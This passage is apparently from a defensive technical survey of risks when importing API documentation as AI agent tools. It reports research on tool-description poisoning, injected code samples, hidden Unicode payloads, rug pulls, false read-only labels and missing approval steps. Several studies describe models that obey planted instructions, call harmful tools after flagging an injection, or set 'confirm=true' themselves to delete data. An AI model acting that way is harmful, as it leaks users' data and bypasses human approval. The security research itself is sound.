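Instructions can also reach a model through a tool's results, but only after the agent calls the tool. Shen and colleagues describe such an incident from early 2025, in which attackers placed malicious files in public GitHub repositories. A developer's assistant read one of the files and then took data from private repositories. An operator can reduce this risk by controlling which outside content the agent reads. A poisoned description, however, is in the model's context from the start of every conversation.

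#### MCPTox

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested tool poisoning with the real tool lists of 45 MCP servers, which contained 353 tools. For each of 1,348 test cases (though a breakdown by type adds up to 1,497), the researchers added one poisoned tool to a server's list and gave the model a harmless request. An attack succeeded if the model then called a legitimate tool in the way the attacker wanted. The researchers recorded the model's output, so the results show what a model would attempt, not what a service would have carried out.

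Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5 percent of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, at 72.8 percent. Models almost never refused, and even the highest refusal rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, was below 3 percent. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the instruction. In 18.9 percent of the failures, however, the model called the poisoned tool itself. The study counts this as a failure because the attacker wanted a less conspicuous call, but an operator would still have reason to worry.

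Attacks that changed one input of a call the user wanted were the most successful, at 46.7 percent. Attacks that added an unrelated call succeeded about 30 percent of the time. This is a problem for operators who rely on people to notice attacks, because an export to the wrong address looks much like the one the user requested.

Wang and colleagues also took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an older test of injection through tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. With Qwen3-8b, a small model, these attacks succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, compared with 41.8 percent for the purpose-built cases. A tool result is the latest text the model has read, while a description is one of many already in its context. An agent that passes a test of one kind of injection may therefore fail a test of the other.

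The user may not notice a successful attack, because the model may still complete the requested task. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) reports on 32 poisoning cases and eight models, most of them released in 2025 or earlier. In three categories of risk, including the leaking of sensitive information, attacks succeeded at least 80 percent of the time in 20 of 24 combinations of model and category. In most combinations, the models also completed the user's task at least 96 percent of the time.

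#### Newer models

Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models in 11 frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and, for comparison, with OpenAI's plain API. They used 45 attack scenarios, actually ran the tools, and set up their own server to receive the stolen data. Overall, 22.9 percent of the attacks succeeded, but the rate varied widely between models. It was 0.4 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 49.7 percent for Amazon's Nova Pro. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8 of 530 runs, and in 223 runs the model explicitly refused, citing the poisoned description.

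The overall success figure combines different kinds of evidence. In 64.9 percent of the 2,113 successes, the evidence is that the agent sent the attacker's tool call. The secret is confirmed to have reached the attacker's server in 12.1 percent of the successes, or about 256 runs, which is less than 3 percent of all runs.

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions. For example, the attack success rate on Qwen3-8b rose from 14 to 41.8 percent with reasoning switched on. The low rates for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 show that more capable models aren't always more vulnerable. A model can be good at both following instructions and judging where they come from, at least for the attacks in these tests.

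Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the text as an injection and then made the harmful call anyway. A monitoring program that searches the model's output for warnings would find one, but the data would already be gone.

Better models may also not help much once the agent has access to a malicious tool. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with two older models. In two attacks that depended mainly on the tool's presence, the newer models still called the malicious tool 94 and 100 percent of the time. In five other attacks, which depended on how the tool's description was worded, the newer models did better on three, by 13 to 18 percentage points, and no better on two.

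#### What protects the model

The choice of framework made little difference to Shaikh and Montaruli's results. In nine of the frameworks, between 23 and 26 percent of attacks succeeded, and none of the 12 had a deliberate defence against tool poisoning. Two had lower success rates by accident: 16.6 percent for Pydantic AI, which rejects two tools with the same name, and 4.6 percent for AG2, which restricts how calls run. The researchers made five disclosures to four vendors, who rejected them all. An operator therefore can't assume that somebody else has defended against tool poisoning.

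A scanner can search descriptions for suspicious wording before they enter the tool library. Shaikh and Montaruli built one from published recommendations. It caught 20 of the 45 scenarios, but it also rejected 7.2 percent of 125 harmless descriptions. At that rate, it would raise about 80 false alarms on the 1,114 tools that AutoMCP generated for GitHub, and a person who has to review that many harmless descriptions will soon stop reading them closely.

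These scanners look for known patterns, so they miss instructions that resemble ordinary documentation. API guides contain many sentences about what a caller must do before or after a call. A scanner that rejected all of them would also reject the 500-euro rule.

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found 660 pairs of an attack and a proposed safeguard. Researchers had tested only 278 of these. The review rates protection as strong in 32 of the tested pairs, partial in 107 and limited in 139. In one source, a filter based on LlamaGuard, a model that screens text, gave only limited protection against poisoned tool descriptions.

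An importer can avoid part of the problem by leaving out the supplier's prose. The names, types and permitted values in a schema are often enough for a currency converter, and somebody at the wholesaler can write a one-sentence description. If a language model writes the description instead, it reads the hostile text and may copy the instruction into its version. The model should therefore have no tools, and a person should compare its description with the original.

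The gate is a second line of defence, and a strong one where it has a suitable rule. If a rule allows exports only to addresses on the wholesaler's list, the gate blocks an export to the attacker, whatever text led the model to request it. The wholesaler has to write this list itself, because the API's documents don't contain it.

### Descriptions that win the choice

A tool's description can also steer a model without giving it any instructions. If several tools can convert an invoice to text, the company whose tool the model picks gets the invoice and perhaps a fee. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that some edits to a tool's description made GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model use it up to ten times as often.

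Wang (2026), who isn't one of the MCPTox researchers, measured in *Advertising to Agents* how much of this comes from plain praise. In each trial, a model chose between two tools whose descriptions differed in one respect. Four phrases of praise, none containing a checkable claim, raised a tool's selection rate by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini. This was at least as effective as adding a verifiable specification. List order had an even larger effect, since the first tool's selection rate was 72 points higher than the second's when their descriptions were identical.

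Praise sometimes led a model to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. When a tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, such as a maximum file size of 5 MB for a 300 MB file, nano chose it in 16 percent of trials without praise and 51 percent with it. But neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, with or without praise. Praise also had almost no effect when the tool asked for personal data it didn't need, though in those trials the request explicitly stated that no personal data was necessary.

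The main results cover two small models, and larger ones may be less susceptible. In Wang's exploratory tests with five models, sales language swayed all of them, though it swayed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least. A warning in the operator's instructions changed the choices of only one of the five.

Changing the format worked better. When the tools' limits were in separate fields and there was no sales text, nano chose the capable tool in 88 percent of the trials with numerical limits, compared with 49 percent when the limit and the sales text were both in prose. An importer can make this change for every tool, since it rewrites the documentation anyway. It can also shuffle the candidates after a search, so that no supplier gains from always being first.

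### The importer: text that becomes code

Some importers produce source code. ToolFactory, for example, makes every tool by adding the API's details to the same template. If an importer doesn't keep the supplier's text separate from its own code, part of a description or an input's name can become code. This code may run as soon as the operator loads the tool, before the model has made any call for a gate to check.

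The general executor doesn't have this weakness, because it reads names and paths as data and never runs them. An importer that has to generate code can get nearly the same protection by storing the supplier's text in a separate data file and accepting only letters, digits and underscores in names.

A similar confusion caused CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in `mcp-remote`, which connects agents to remote MCP servers. During login, the server supplies the address of the login page. Shen and colleagues report that a malicious server could supply an address that made the program run commands on the user's computer. The flaw affected hundreds of thousands of developer environments. An OpenAPI file can also contain login addresses, so an importer should check that each is an ordinary web address before any other program uses it.

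*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats such software flaws separately from poisoned text, but attributes both to programs that don't sufficiently check the data passing through tool interfaces. The two need different remedies, because careful programming can prevent text from being run as code but can't prevent a model from following an instruction in a description it has to read.

#### Addresses that lead elsewhere

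If a forged specification lists the attacker's server, the first call sends the wholesaler's login key to the attacker. The server can forward each request to the real service and return the real response, so the clerk notices nothing and trial calls also succeed.

The executor often runs inside the company's network, where it can reach systems that outsiders can't, such as a database or a router's settings page. An attacker can use the agent to get past the firewall by listing the address of one of these systems as the "server" in a specification. Security specialists call this server-side request forgery.

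Docker's importer refuses internal addresses, which protects the machines behind the firewall. This doesn't stop the login key from being sent to the attacker's server, because that server has an ordinary public address. Having the operator type in the address, as FastMCP does, protects both the machines and the key.

A specification can contain other addresses to check besides the main server's. OpenAPI lets a file name a different server for a single operation, so one of 600 operations could send its data elsewhere. For some login methods, the file also contains the address where the executor exchanges a secret for an access token. A `$ref` can point to another file or website, which can make the importer send a request while still reading the specification. A cautious importer follows references only within the file, lists every address it finds, and ties each login key to one server.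 The executor should also drop the key if a server redirects the request to another server.

### Sample code as a way in

An importer like Doc2Agent, which has a model write a function for each operation, may learn from the sample code in a tutorial, and so may an agent that reads the manual directly. If a sample contains a harmful step among the useful ones, the model can copy it too. Training the model to refuse suspicious instructions may not help, because the sample contains no instructions to the model.

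In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026; not the team behind DRAFT) tested this with agent skills, which can include sample code and scripts. According to *MalSkillBench* (2026), malicious content can be in a skill's metadata, instructions or scripts. Qu and colleagues put it in the documentation's code examples and configuration templates. They used a model to generate 1,070 poisoned skills from 81 examples written by experts, then gave agents ordinary tasks that involved these skills.

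The table gives the share of poisoned skills whose harmful code actually ran in two of the four agent programs:

| Model | Claude Code | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 10.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 2.4% | 27.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.3% | 25.5% |

Claude Code has its own security checks, while OpenHands relies on the model's judgement. GLM-4.7 ran harmful code about 11 times as often without those checks, so with this model nearly all the protection came from the surrounding program. The last figure for OpenHands is probably too low, because 64.5 percent of those runs ended in technical errors.

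When the researchers wrote the harmful step as an explicit instruction instead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code never carried it out. The 2.3 percent for poisoned examples is small compared with the MCPTox results, but the agent had no way to detect the attack, and one successful attack can be enough to expose a login key.

A program that analysed the skills without running them caught 90.7 percent, and 2.5 percent got past both the analysis and the model. After the team reported its findings, the makers of the agent programs confirmed four security problems and fixed two. All these figures assume that the attacker has already got the agent to load the poisoned skill, but the public collection the study cites holds over 631,000 skills and does not require a security review.

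The simplest protection is for the importer not to reuse any sample code. It can take the input names and request format from the sample and let the general executor send the request. If a model has to write code, the code should run on a separate machine that can reach only the documented service.

Poisoned examples can come from records of past runs or calls, as well as from documents. *SkillPoison* (2026) examines agents that write their own skills from their successful runs, and reports that harmful guidance can get into a skill without anyone editing the skill or the program that writes it. An importer that learns from recorded calls has the same weakness. If somebody makes 50 successful exports to one outside address, the importer may present that address as the usual destination.

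### The constraint extractor: rules that serve the attacker

A hostile supplier can also target the program that decides which calls need a check, most easily with a false annotation. If the supplier marks `POST /exports` as read-only, a host that runs read-only tools automatically will send customer data without approval. Shaikh and Montaruli list false annotations as a separate class, one of 25 in their taxonomy.

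An omission is harder to find, because everything in the description is true and no word in it is suspicious. For example, a supplier can leave out that a tool for converting invoices also keeps a copy of each one. Shi and colleagues found undeclared effects in many ordinary MCP tools, so an omission isn't good evidence of bad intent.

A supplier can also invent a precondition. For example, a forged guide might require an export to an outside "audit" address before every refund. The importer would record this requirement as "stated", with a correct quotation and page number, because it is in the guide. Source checks protect against preconditions that a model invents, but not those that a supplier writes into the guide. In a poisoned tool description, the same claim would only influence the model, but as a compiled rule, the safety gate would enforce it by holding every refund until the export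 had taken place.

False rules can also loosen a limit. An example is a rule that all refunds below 5,000 euros are approved in advance. If the gate treated this as an exception to the 500-euro rule, a clerk could refund 4,000 euros without a manager's approval.

These attacks all depend on the supplier's statements being able to remove a check or cause an additional call. An importer can test for both with ordinary code. It can compare each new rule with the existing ones and hold any rule that allows a call they block. It can also hold any rule that makes one call depend on another, especially if the other call sends data out. Some held rules will be legitimate, such as one that requires a login before a refund, so a person has to decide which to accept. The operator's approval policy should set how much authority a supplier's statements have.

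Trial calls can disprove a read-only label but not confirm one, least of all if a hostile service recognises the test account.

The extractor also needs protection. If it uses a language model, hostile text might cause the model to leave out a rule or report that a document contains none. A fixed output format helps because it allows the model to fill in only an operation, a condition and a quotation. To find omitted rules, a program can list the sentences that contain words such as "must", "only" or "approval" but for which the extractor produced no record.

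### The reviewer: approving one text and importing another

Many of these defences end with a person reading and approving the documentation. That works only if the person sees what the model will receive. Text hidden in a PDF can make the two differ, and so can tool definitions.

In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, Rashidi (2026) points out that an MCP host displays a tool's description once, when the user approves the server, and sends it to the model at every step afterwards. The protocol doesn't require the displayed text to match the text sent to the model. Some characters are invisible in ordinary programs, so the model can receive text that a reviewer can't see.

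Rashidi tried eight techniques for getting hostile text into a model's input through an MCP server, placing the text in five places, such as descriptions, schemas and error messages. All eight delivered the text. A simple filter for suspicious phrases missed four. Only the technique that used invisible characters hid the text from the reviewer, so a careful person could in principle have caught the other seven. The results were identical with three independently written server libraries, which suggests that the cause is the protocol and not a mistake in one program. The tests measured only delivery, not how often a model would have followed the hostile text.

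Hidden characters are easier to deal with than misleading sentences, because an importer can detect them without interpreting the text. It can reject any description that contains invisible characters, or show those characters to the reviewer as codes. API descriptions in most languages need few of them, so this should cause few false alarms. The importer should also show the complete description, since an approval window that cuts it off after three lines also hides text from the reviewer.

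#### Changes after approval

A supplier can also mislead reviewers by publishing a harmless tool, waiting for operators to approve it, and then replacing its description. Security researchers call this a rug pull. An MCP server can notify the host that its tools have changed, but this only prompts the host to fetch the new list and doesn't require it to ask for approval again. In Rashidi's tests, a changed definition never triggered a new request for consent.

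An importer that downloads an OpenAPI file each time the agent starts has the same problem. Suppose the wholesaler approved the invoicing tools in May, and in June the file lists a new server address. The importer would send the login key there without anyone having approved the new address. Storing the approved version and comparing its fingerprint with that of each new download prevents this. The comparison should cover everything that reaches the model or the executor, including schemas, labels and addresses, because a change in any of them can be as harmful as a change in the description.

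A vendor can change what a call does without changing its documentation, and comparing documents will not detect this. If `POST /exports` starts sending a second copy to another company, the documentation's fingerprint still matches. Repeating the trial calls from time to time may reveal a careless change, but a deliberate one can be invisible from outside. The operator's remaining protection is to limit what the tool receives, for example by giving it a login key that can read only one department's invoices.

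Operators should also decide in advance what to do when they discover a hostile change. Removing the tool stops further calls, but the attacker may still have the key, and skills or descriptions derived from the document may still contain its text. The operator must also cancel the key, delete everything the importer made from that version, and check the log for calls since the change. There is little research to guide this work. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues collected, 14 repair a compromised system and only 2 concern recovery after an incident.

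## Deciding what to trust and what needs approval

A supplier whom nobody would trust with a login key may still be the best source for the name of an input. The invoicing service expects refund amounts in `amount_cents`, and the wholesaler can't change that, because the service would reject anything else. The operator therefore has to decide field by field how much authority the documentation gets. For each field, it helps to ask who knows the correct value and what a wrong one could do:

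| Field | Who decides | What a false value could do |
|---|---|---|
| Names, types and formats of inputs | Supplier | The service rejects the call |
| Method and path | Supplier, but only on a server the operator approved | The call runs a different operation |
| Tool name and description | Supplier drafts, operator edits | The model picks the wrong tool or follows a planted instruction |
| Read-only and similar labels | Operator, after tests | The host skips a confirmation it should have shown |
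| Server and login addresses | Operator | The login key goes to a stranger |
| Login key and its rights | Operator | The agent can do more than its tasks need |
| Which operations become tools | Operator | The agent gets `DELETE /customers/{id}` |
| Limits, approval levels and approvers | Operator | A clerk pays out 4,000 euros alone |

The supplier and the operator can each decide part of how a single input is used. The supplier decides that `POST /exports` takes an address, and the operator decides which addresses are allowed. For refunds, the supplier chooses the unit and the operator sets the maximum.

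### When a label counts as trusted

Tool annotations are optional labels that declare a tool read-only or destructive. Model Context Protocol states that "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers." A March 2026 blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains that a host can't act on a read-only label from an untrusted server. The label mainly lets the host skip a confirmation, which makes sense only if the label is true. A host can accept a label from any server if it adds a check, but should verify a label that removes one.

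The rule doesn't define a trusted server, and importing makes it harder to judge which servers to trust. The operator usually runs the MCP server that an importer generates, so the host will probably be set to trust it, but the labels may come from the vendor's file or from a guess. When Docker's importer labels `GET /invoices/{id}/remind` read-only because it uses GET, the host receives this guess from the operator's own server. An importer should record where each label came from and pass on a read-only label only after somebody at the wholesaler has confirmed it.

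Even an honest supplier can mislabel a tool, for example by forgetting that an operation sends email. Doshi and colleagues expect that operators can trust the labels of tools made in-house, while tools from an open market would need certification or a trusted vendor. Model Context Protocol advises against relying on any label for a guarantee. If a tool must not send data out, the operator should block its network access.

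### Supplied rules may tighten limits but not loosen them

The same reasoning applies to the rules an importer extracts from a guide. Let O be the set of calls that the operator's rules allow, and S the set that the supplier's rules allow. If the gate allows only calls in both sets, O ∩ S, no supplied rule can add a call that the operator hasn't allowed. For a gate that can also hold a call for approval, the strictest verdict applies:

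```python
def decide(call):
    verdicts = [operator_verdict(call)]   # "refuse" if not admitted
    verdicts += [rule(call) for rule in supplier_rules]
    return max(verdicts, key=["allow", "hold", "refuse"].index)
```

If a forged guide lists all refunds below 5,000 euros as pre-approved, the supplier's rule returns "allow" for a 4,000-euro refund, but the operator's rule returns "hold", so the gate holds the refund. If the real vendor raises its limit from 500 to 800 euros in next year's guide, the gate's limit stays at 500 euros until the wholesaler agrees to the change.

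This works well for prohibitions, but obligations are a problem. A forged rule that requires an "audit" export before every refund is formally a restriction, because it only blocks refunds that have no earlier export. In practice it compels an action, because when the gate refuses a refund and reports the missing export, the model will probably make the export to finish its task. Doshi and colleagues keep required calls in a separate category from blocked ones, and an importer should do the same.

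An importer can safely adopt some obligations without asking, such as "look up the invoice before refunding it", if the operator has already allowed the required call to run unattended. Any obligation that sends, changes or pays something needs a person's approval. The gate must also check the required call separately, so the export would still fail if the address isn't on the wholesaler's list. The gate's error messages should use the operator's words, because quoting the supplier's rule would put the supplier's instruction in front of the model just as it generates its next step after a blocked call.

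Prohibitions can do harm too. A guide that forbids refunds above one cent disables the refund tool, and staff who can't work may ask for the whole gate to be switched off. A prohibition can also steer the agent to a different tool. If one currency converter's documentation forbids its use for euros, the agent will use another converter, perhaps one owned by whoever wrote the rule. Prohibitions can also block protective calls, such as one that cancels a mistaken payment. The tighten-only principle limits what a hostile supplier can make an agent do, but it doesn't keep the agent useful. Before adopting a new prohibition, an operator should count how many legitimate calls it would have blocked in the past month.

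### Who asks a person before a destructive call

Once the operator has decided that a call needs approval, some component has to stop the call and ask the user. Under MCP, the host can show a prompt before forwarding the call, or the server can ask the user through the host. The protocol recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but it leaves the mechanism to the host and server. *When Neither Side Confirms* measured what happens with default settings.

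#### Servers

The researchers read the code of 1,000 repositories from the official MCP registry, the 200 most popular and 800 chosen at random. They sorted destructive tools, which include those that send messages or move money, by the strongest confirmation in the server:

| Confirmation in the server | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| None, and no destructive label | 70% |
| A destructive label only | 20% |
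| A flag the model can set, such as `confirm=true` | 8.9% |
| A question to the user, but the tool runs anyway if the host can't show it | 0.2% |
| The tool refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90 percent therefore have no confirmation in the server (95 percent confidence interval: 82 to 95 percent). The split between the first two rows is much less certain, since the interval for the first row alone is 43 to 88 percent.

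These estimates needed a large correction. A program had searched 16,711 tools for signs that they were destructive, such as "delete" or "send" in a name, and flagged 1,995. Language models then classified a sample of 366 flagged tools and found 269 destructive. The models also listed every tool in 40 of the repositories to check what the program had missed. It had flagged only 54 of the 319 destructive tools there, missing 83 percent. None of the missed tools required an answer from a person. The 90 percent figure includes these missed tools, but this part of the estimate is based on just 40 repositories.

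Many of the missed tools came from framework wrappers or tables instead of individually written code. Importers also produce tools this way, so an operator who scans an imported tool library for dangerous names should expect the scan to miss some tools too.

A model can set a flag like `confirm=true` without asking anyone, so the flag is not a reliable safeguard. The researchers tested this with a harmless server that deletes notes from a list. They planted an instruction in the list to delete a second note that the user hadn't mentioned. When the flag was in place and the planted text didn't mention it, four of the five low-cost models in the test attempted this deletion, in a total of 169 runs. In 127 of those runs, the model set the flag itself and the note was deleted.

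#### Elicitation

Elicitation is MCP's method for a server to ask the user a question. The host first declares that it can show such questions. If the model then calls a tool that needs confirmation, the server returns a question in place of a result. For the deletion of a customer, it could look like this, in the format that Model Context Protocol gives:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
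  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm_delete": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Delete customer 88, Miller Ltd?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "confirm": { "type": "boolean" } },
          "required": ["confirm"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "(text that the host returns unchanged)"
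}
```

The host shows the user the question, then repeats the call with the answer attached. Unlike a flag, the answer can be evidence that a person agreed, because it doesn't have to pass through the model. A hostile server could use a form to collect passwords, so the Model Context Protocol forbids servers from using forms to request sensitive information. The host must also show which server sent the request and let the user decline.

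The protocol doesn't specify what a server should do if the host can't show questions to the user. In the sample, 168 tools use elicitation by default to ask the user before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question, 100 of them fall back to a flag the model can set, 30 proceed without asking, and 38 refuse. One of the servers that proceed has a tool for dropping a whole database.

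A vendor's ordinary web API has no elicitation, which is a way to ask the user a question during a tool call. An imported tool therefore won't ask the user anything unless the operator adds a question to the importer's server. If the operator adds one, the tool should refuse the call when it gets no answer.

#### Hosts

The second half of the study covers 41 popular open-source hosts and agent SDKs (kits for building agents). Of these, 32 have no approval step by default, including all 16 SDKs and 16 of the 25 finished applications. Seven hosts, among them VS Code and Gemini CLI, prompt before ordinary tool calls. One has a language model decide, and one, Codex CLI, decides from the annotations. For the other 39, labeling a tool as destructive, even correctly, did not change whether the user got a prompt.

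Some server developers skip confirmation because they expect the host to ask for it, and SDK makers leave it to whoever builds the application. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but together they often mean that nobody asks for confirmation.

#### Both sides together

The researchers then paired the 269 destructive tools with the hosts. In 60.7 percent of the pairs with the 25 applications, the call runs without any enforced approval. They also calculated the effect of three changes:

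| Default | Destructive tool runs without approval | Server refuses because it can't ask | Prompt for a flagged but harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host shows elicitation questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

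Better support for elicitation would achieve little, because so few tools use it. Asking users to approve every tool without a safe label would close most of the gap, but it would interrupt them far more often. The last column covers tools that the search program flagged but the models classified as harmless, such as one with an alarming name. It doesn't show how many prompts a user would get in a day.

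The 5.4 percent figure is also too low. It covers destructive tools labeled as safe, but the search program missed some of these. Including them raises the figure to at least 10.6 percent across all 41 hosts. An imported reminder tool with Docker's read-only label would also count as a destructive tool labeled as safe.

The 60.7 percent is a share of tool-application pairs, not of actual calls, and a rarely used application counts as much as a popular one. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers it to 47.5 percent, although the results for those products had to come from documentation. Users can also change the defaults. For an operator, the behavior of its own host matters more than the average, and a single test call to a harmless tool labelled destructive will show whether that host prompts for approval.

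### Approvals that people read

*When Neither Side Confirms* measures whether a confirmation prompt exists, not whether anybody reads it. Doshi and colleagues warn that people get used to frequent prompts and stop paying attention. A clerk who confirms 50 harmless tool calls a day will probably confirm a harmful one too.

The operator can reduce approval prompts by having the gate decide everything that a rule can settle. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker, whom some customers will inevitably deceive, so companies use software to limit how much the worker can refund. The wholesaler's 500-euro check works the same way, so smaller refunds need no approval prompt.

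Host prompts and elicitation questions both go to the person using the agent, in this case the clerk. The clerk's "yes" can't replace a manager's approval, so the gate has to send requests for that approval to the managers' own approval system. In the study's terms, this is an out-of-band channel, and servers used one in fewer than 1 percent of server-application pairs.

The approval prompt should describe the action in terms the approver can check, for example "Refund 600.00 euros to Miller Ltd for invoice 204". The wholesaler's own program should write this text from the inputs and the invoice record. If the wording comes from the supplier's description, a hostile supplier can make an export look like a backup.

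Operators can add an approval step without building a new agent. Of the 16 SDKs, 12 offer an approval option or a place to insert a check before each call. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes another example, from IBM. When the agent's code contains a call to a listed tool, a check outside the model's reasoning pauses the agent until a person confirms. The system can also add the operator's guidance to a tool description for one session without changing the stored definition. With all the system's policies on, one open model completed 82.3 percent of 26 business tasks, compared with 49.2 percent without them. These tests measured completed tasks, so they don't show how many harmful calls the approval step would stop.

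### Permissions for one task

Even a well-chosen tool library gives the agent more access than most tasks need. A clerk who asks for one refund doesn't need an agent that can refund every invoice. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a system that sets separate limits for each task. (They are a third team, besides those behind τ^τ-Bench and DCIChecker.) Before the agent reads any outside data, a language model turns the user's request into rules about tools and inputs. For the refund of 125 euros on invoice 204, the rules could be:

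```text
allow list_invoices
allow create_refund when id == "204" and amount_cents == 12500
```

An ordinary program checks each call against these rules and blocks everything they don't allow. If an invoice contains a planted instruction to export customer data, the export fails because no rule allows it. But the rules cover only the inputs of a single call, so a second refund of 125 euros on the same invoice would pass.

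#### Comparing two policies

Sometimes an agent discovers during a task that it needs another tool. The model can then propose new rules, but by this time it may have read hostile text. Progent therefore compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver checks this by searching for a call that P′ allows and P doesn't. If it finds one, the change is an expansion and needs approval:

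| Old rule for refunds | Proposed rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 euros on invoice 204 | Up to 125 euros on invoice 204 | Narrower, so automatic |
| Up to 500 euros on invoice 204 | The same, plus exports | Expansion |
| Up to 500 euros on invoice 204 | Up to 100 euros on any invoice | Expansion, despite the lower maximum |

The third case shows why a comparison of single numbers isn't enough. The maximum falls, but the agent gains access to all other invoices.

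#### Results and limits

Progent cut the success rate of attacks through planted text from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, a test with simulated banking, travel and office tasks. On ASB, a second collection of attacks, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Agents with Progent completed about as many ordinary tasks as without it.

In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore mostly show that GPT-4o wrote narrow rules, and are little evidence of how well the solver protects the agent. On AgentDojo, the first set of rules, without updates, reduced the attack success rate to 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of the proposed updates were expansions, so asking the user to approve each one would require a tolerable number of prompts, though one task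 can involve several updates.

Shi and colleagues assume that tool definitions are trustworthy, an assumption that is less reliable when tools are imported. The model that writes the rules also reads these definitions, so a poisoned description could lead it to allow the attacker's call in the first policy. Most of the successful attacks on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions resembled legitimate ones, and a hostile supplier would try to get its tool chosen in the same way. Handwritten rules stopped these attacks too.

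Progent also lets an operator set general rules that take priority over the rules for each task. Shi and colleagues state that a task's rules can then never allow more than the general rules do, but their published procedure guarantees this only for calls that a general rule explicitly forbids. If no general rule mentions a call, the task's rules determine whether it is allowed. If a general rule explicitly allows a call, the task's rules can't forbid it. An operator who wants supplied or model-written rules only to add restrictions should require each call to pass both sets of rules separately.

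### When the documentation changes

Pinning means keeping the approved version of a tool in use until somebody approves another. The operator has to store the approved copy, because a public registry may not. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that the official MCP registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions. The registry's data therefore doesn't show when a server's tools change.

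Sooner or later the vendor changes the API, and the operator has to accept a new version. That version can be unsafe even if it is backward compatible, meaning that all old calls still work. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes how Desktop Commander, an MCP server that runs commands on the user's computer, added an optional `shell` input to one of its tools. Every old call remained valid, but the agent could now choose which program would interpret its commands, and a safety rule written for one interpreter may not work for another. Similarly, adding an optional `pay_to` input to refunds in the invoicing API would be backward compatible but would let the agent choose who gets the money.

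A study of 604 releases of 39 MCP packages found 580 backward-compatible changes to a tool's inputs. Of these, 412 allowed something new. Many were minor, such as a larger page size, but at least 76 added or widened an input that affects what the tool acts on, where data goes or how a command runs. Most of the 76 come from a few packages, so the rate elsewhere could be much lower. The researchers also examined eight MCP clients and scanners and found none that asks for new approval when a tool's inputs widen, although they couldn't determine the behaviour of two.

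Asking a person to approve every change is safe but tiring. Over the releases in the study, pinning the input schema would have led to 1,197 requests for approval, and pinning the descriptions as well would have led to 2,004. Requesting approval only when a schema allows something new, or when the program can't determine whether it does, required 645.

Such a rule is easy to get wrong. In a test with artificial changes, an earlier version of the team's program accepted 27 of 330 widening changes without asking for approval. In 24 of them, an input had been removed. Removing an input can widen what a tool does, even though it looks like a restriction. For example, if a payment tool loses its `currency` input, the service chooses the currency.

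#### Comparing field by field

For an imported API, the comparison has to cover more than the input schema:

| Change in the new version | What the importer should do |
|---|---|
| Server address, login address or required rights | Stop and ask the operator |
| Method or path | Treat the operation as new and test it again |
| New input, whether optional or required, or a wider range of values | Ask, and keep the old schema until someone answers |
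| Changed default, or an input that disappears | Stop and ask, because old calls may now have a different effect |
| Narrower range, or an existing optional input that becomes required | Accept, then test whether the agent's usual calls still work |
| Read-only label added | Ignore it until tests and a person confirm it |
| Read-only label removed | Remove it at once and ask what the tool now changes |
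| Description | Extract the rules again and have a person read the difference |
| New operation | Leave it out until somebody asks for it |

Stricter documentation otherwise needs no review, but the removed label does. Although the new label is stricter, the vendor may have removed the old one because the tool now does more.

If the operator writes its own descriptions for the model, a change in the supplier's text is less urgent because the model never reads that text. The change can still add a rule or reveal a new effect. Approvals should also be tied to the fingerprint of the approved version. Ameur and colleagues report that VS Code stores them under the tool's identifier, so a user who chose "always allow" for one version may also have allowed later versions.

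#### Repeating the tests

A tool can also change while its documentation stays the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools on 16 real MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven began to return different responses, even though the version numbers stayed the same throughout.

This method is simple enough for an importer to copy. When the operator admits a tool, a program records the tool's responses to many valid test inputs. Later, it repeats a random selection of these calls and compares the new responses with the recorded ones, ignoring details that always change, such as timestamps. The random selection makes it harder for a hostile service to prepare the expected answers. In one set of tests, 64 calls were enough to detect every tool whose changes affected any of the recorded responses. Two other changed tools passed every time because their changes affected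 none of those responses.

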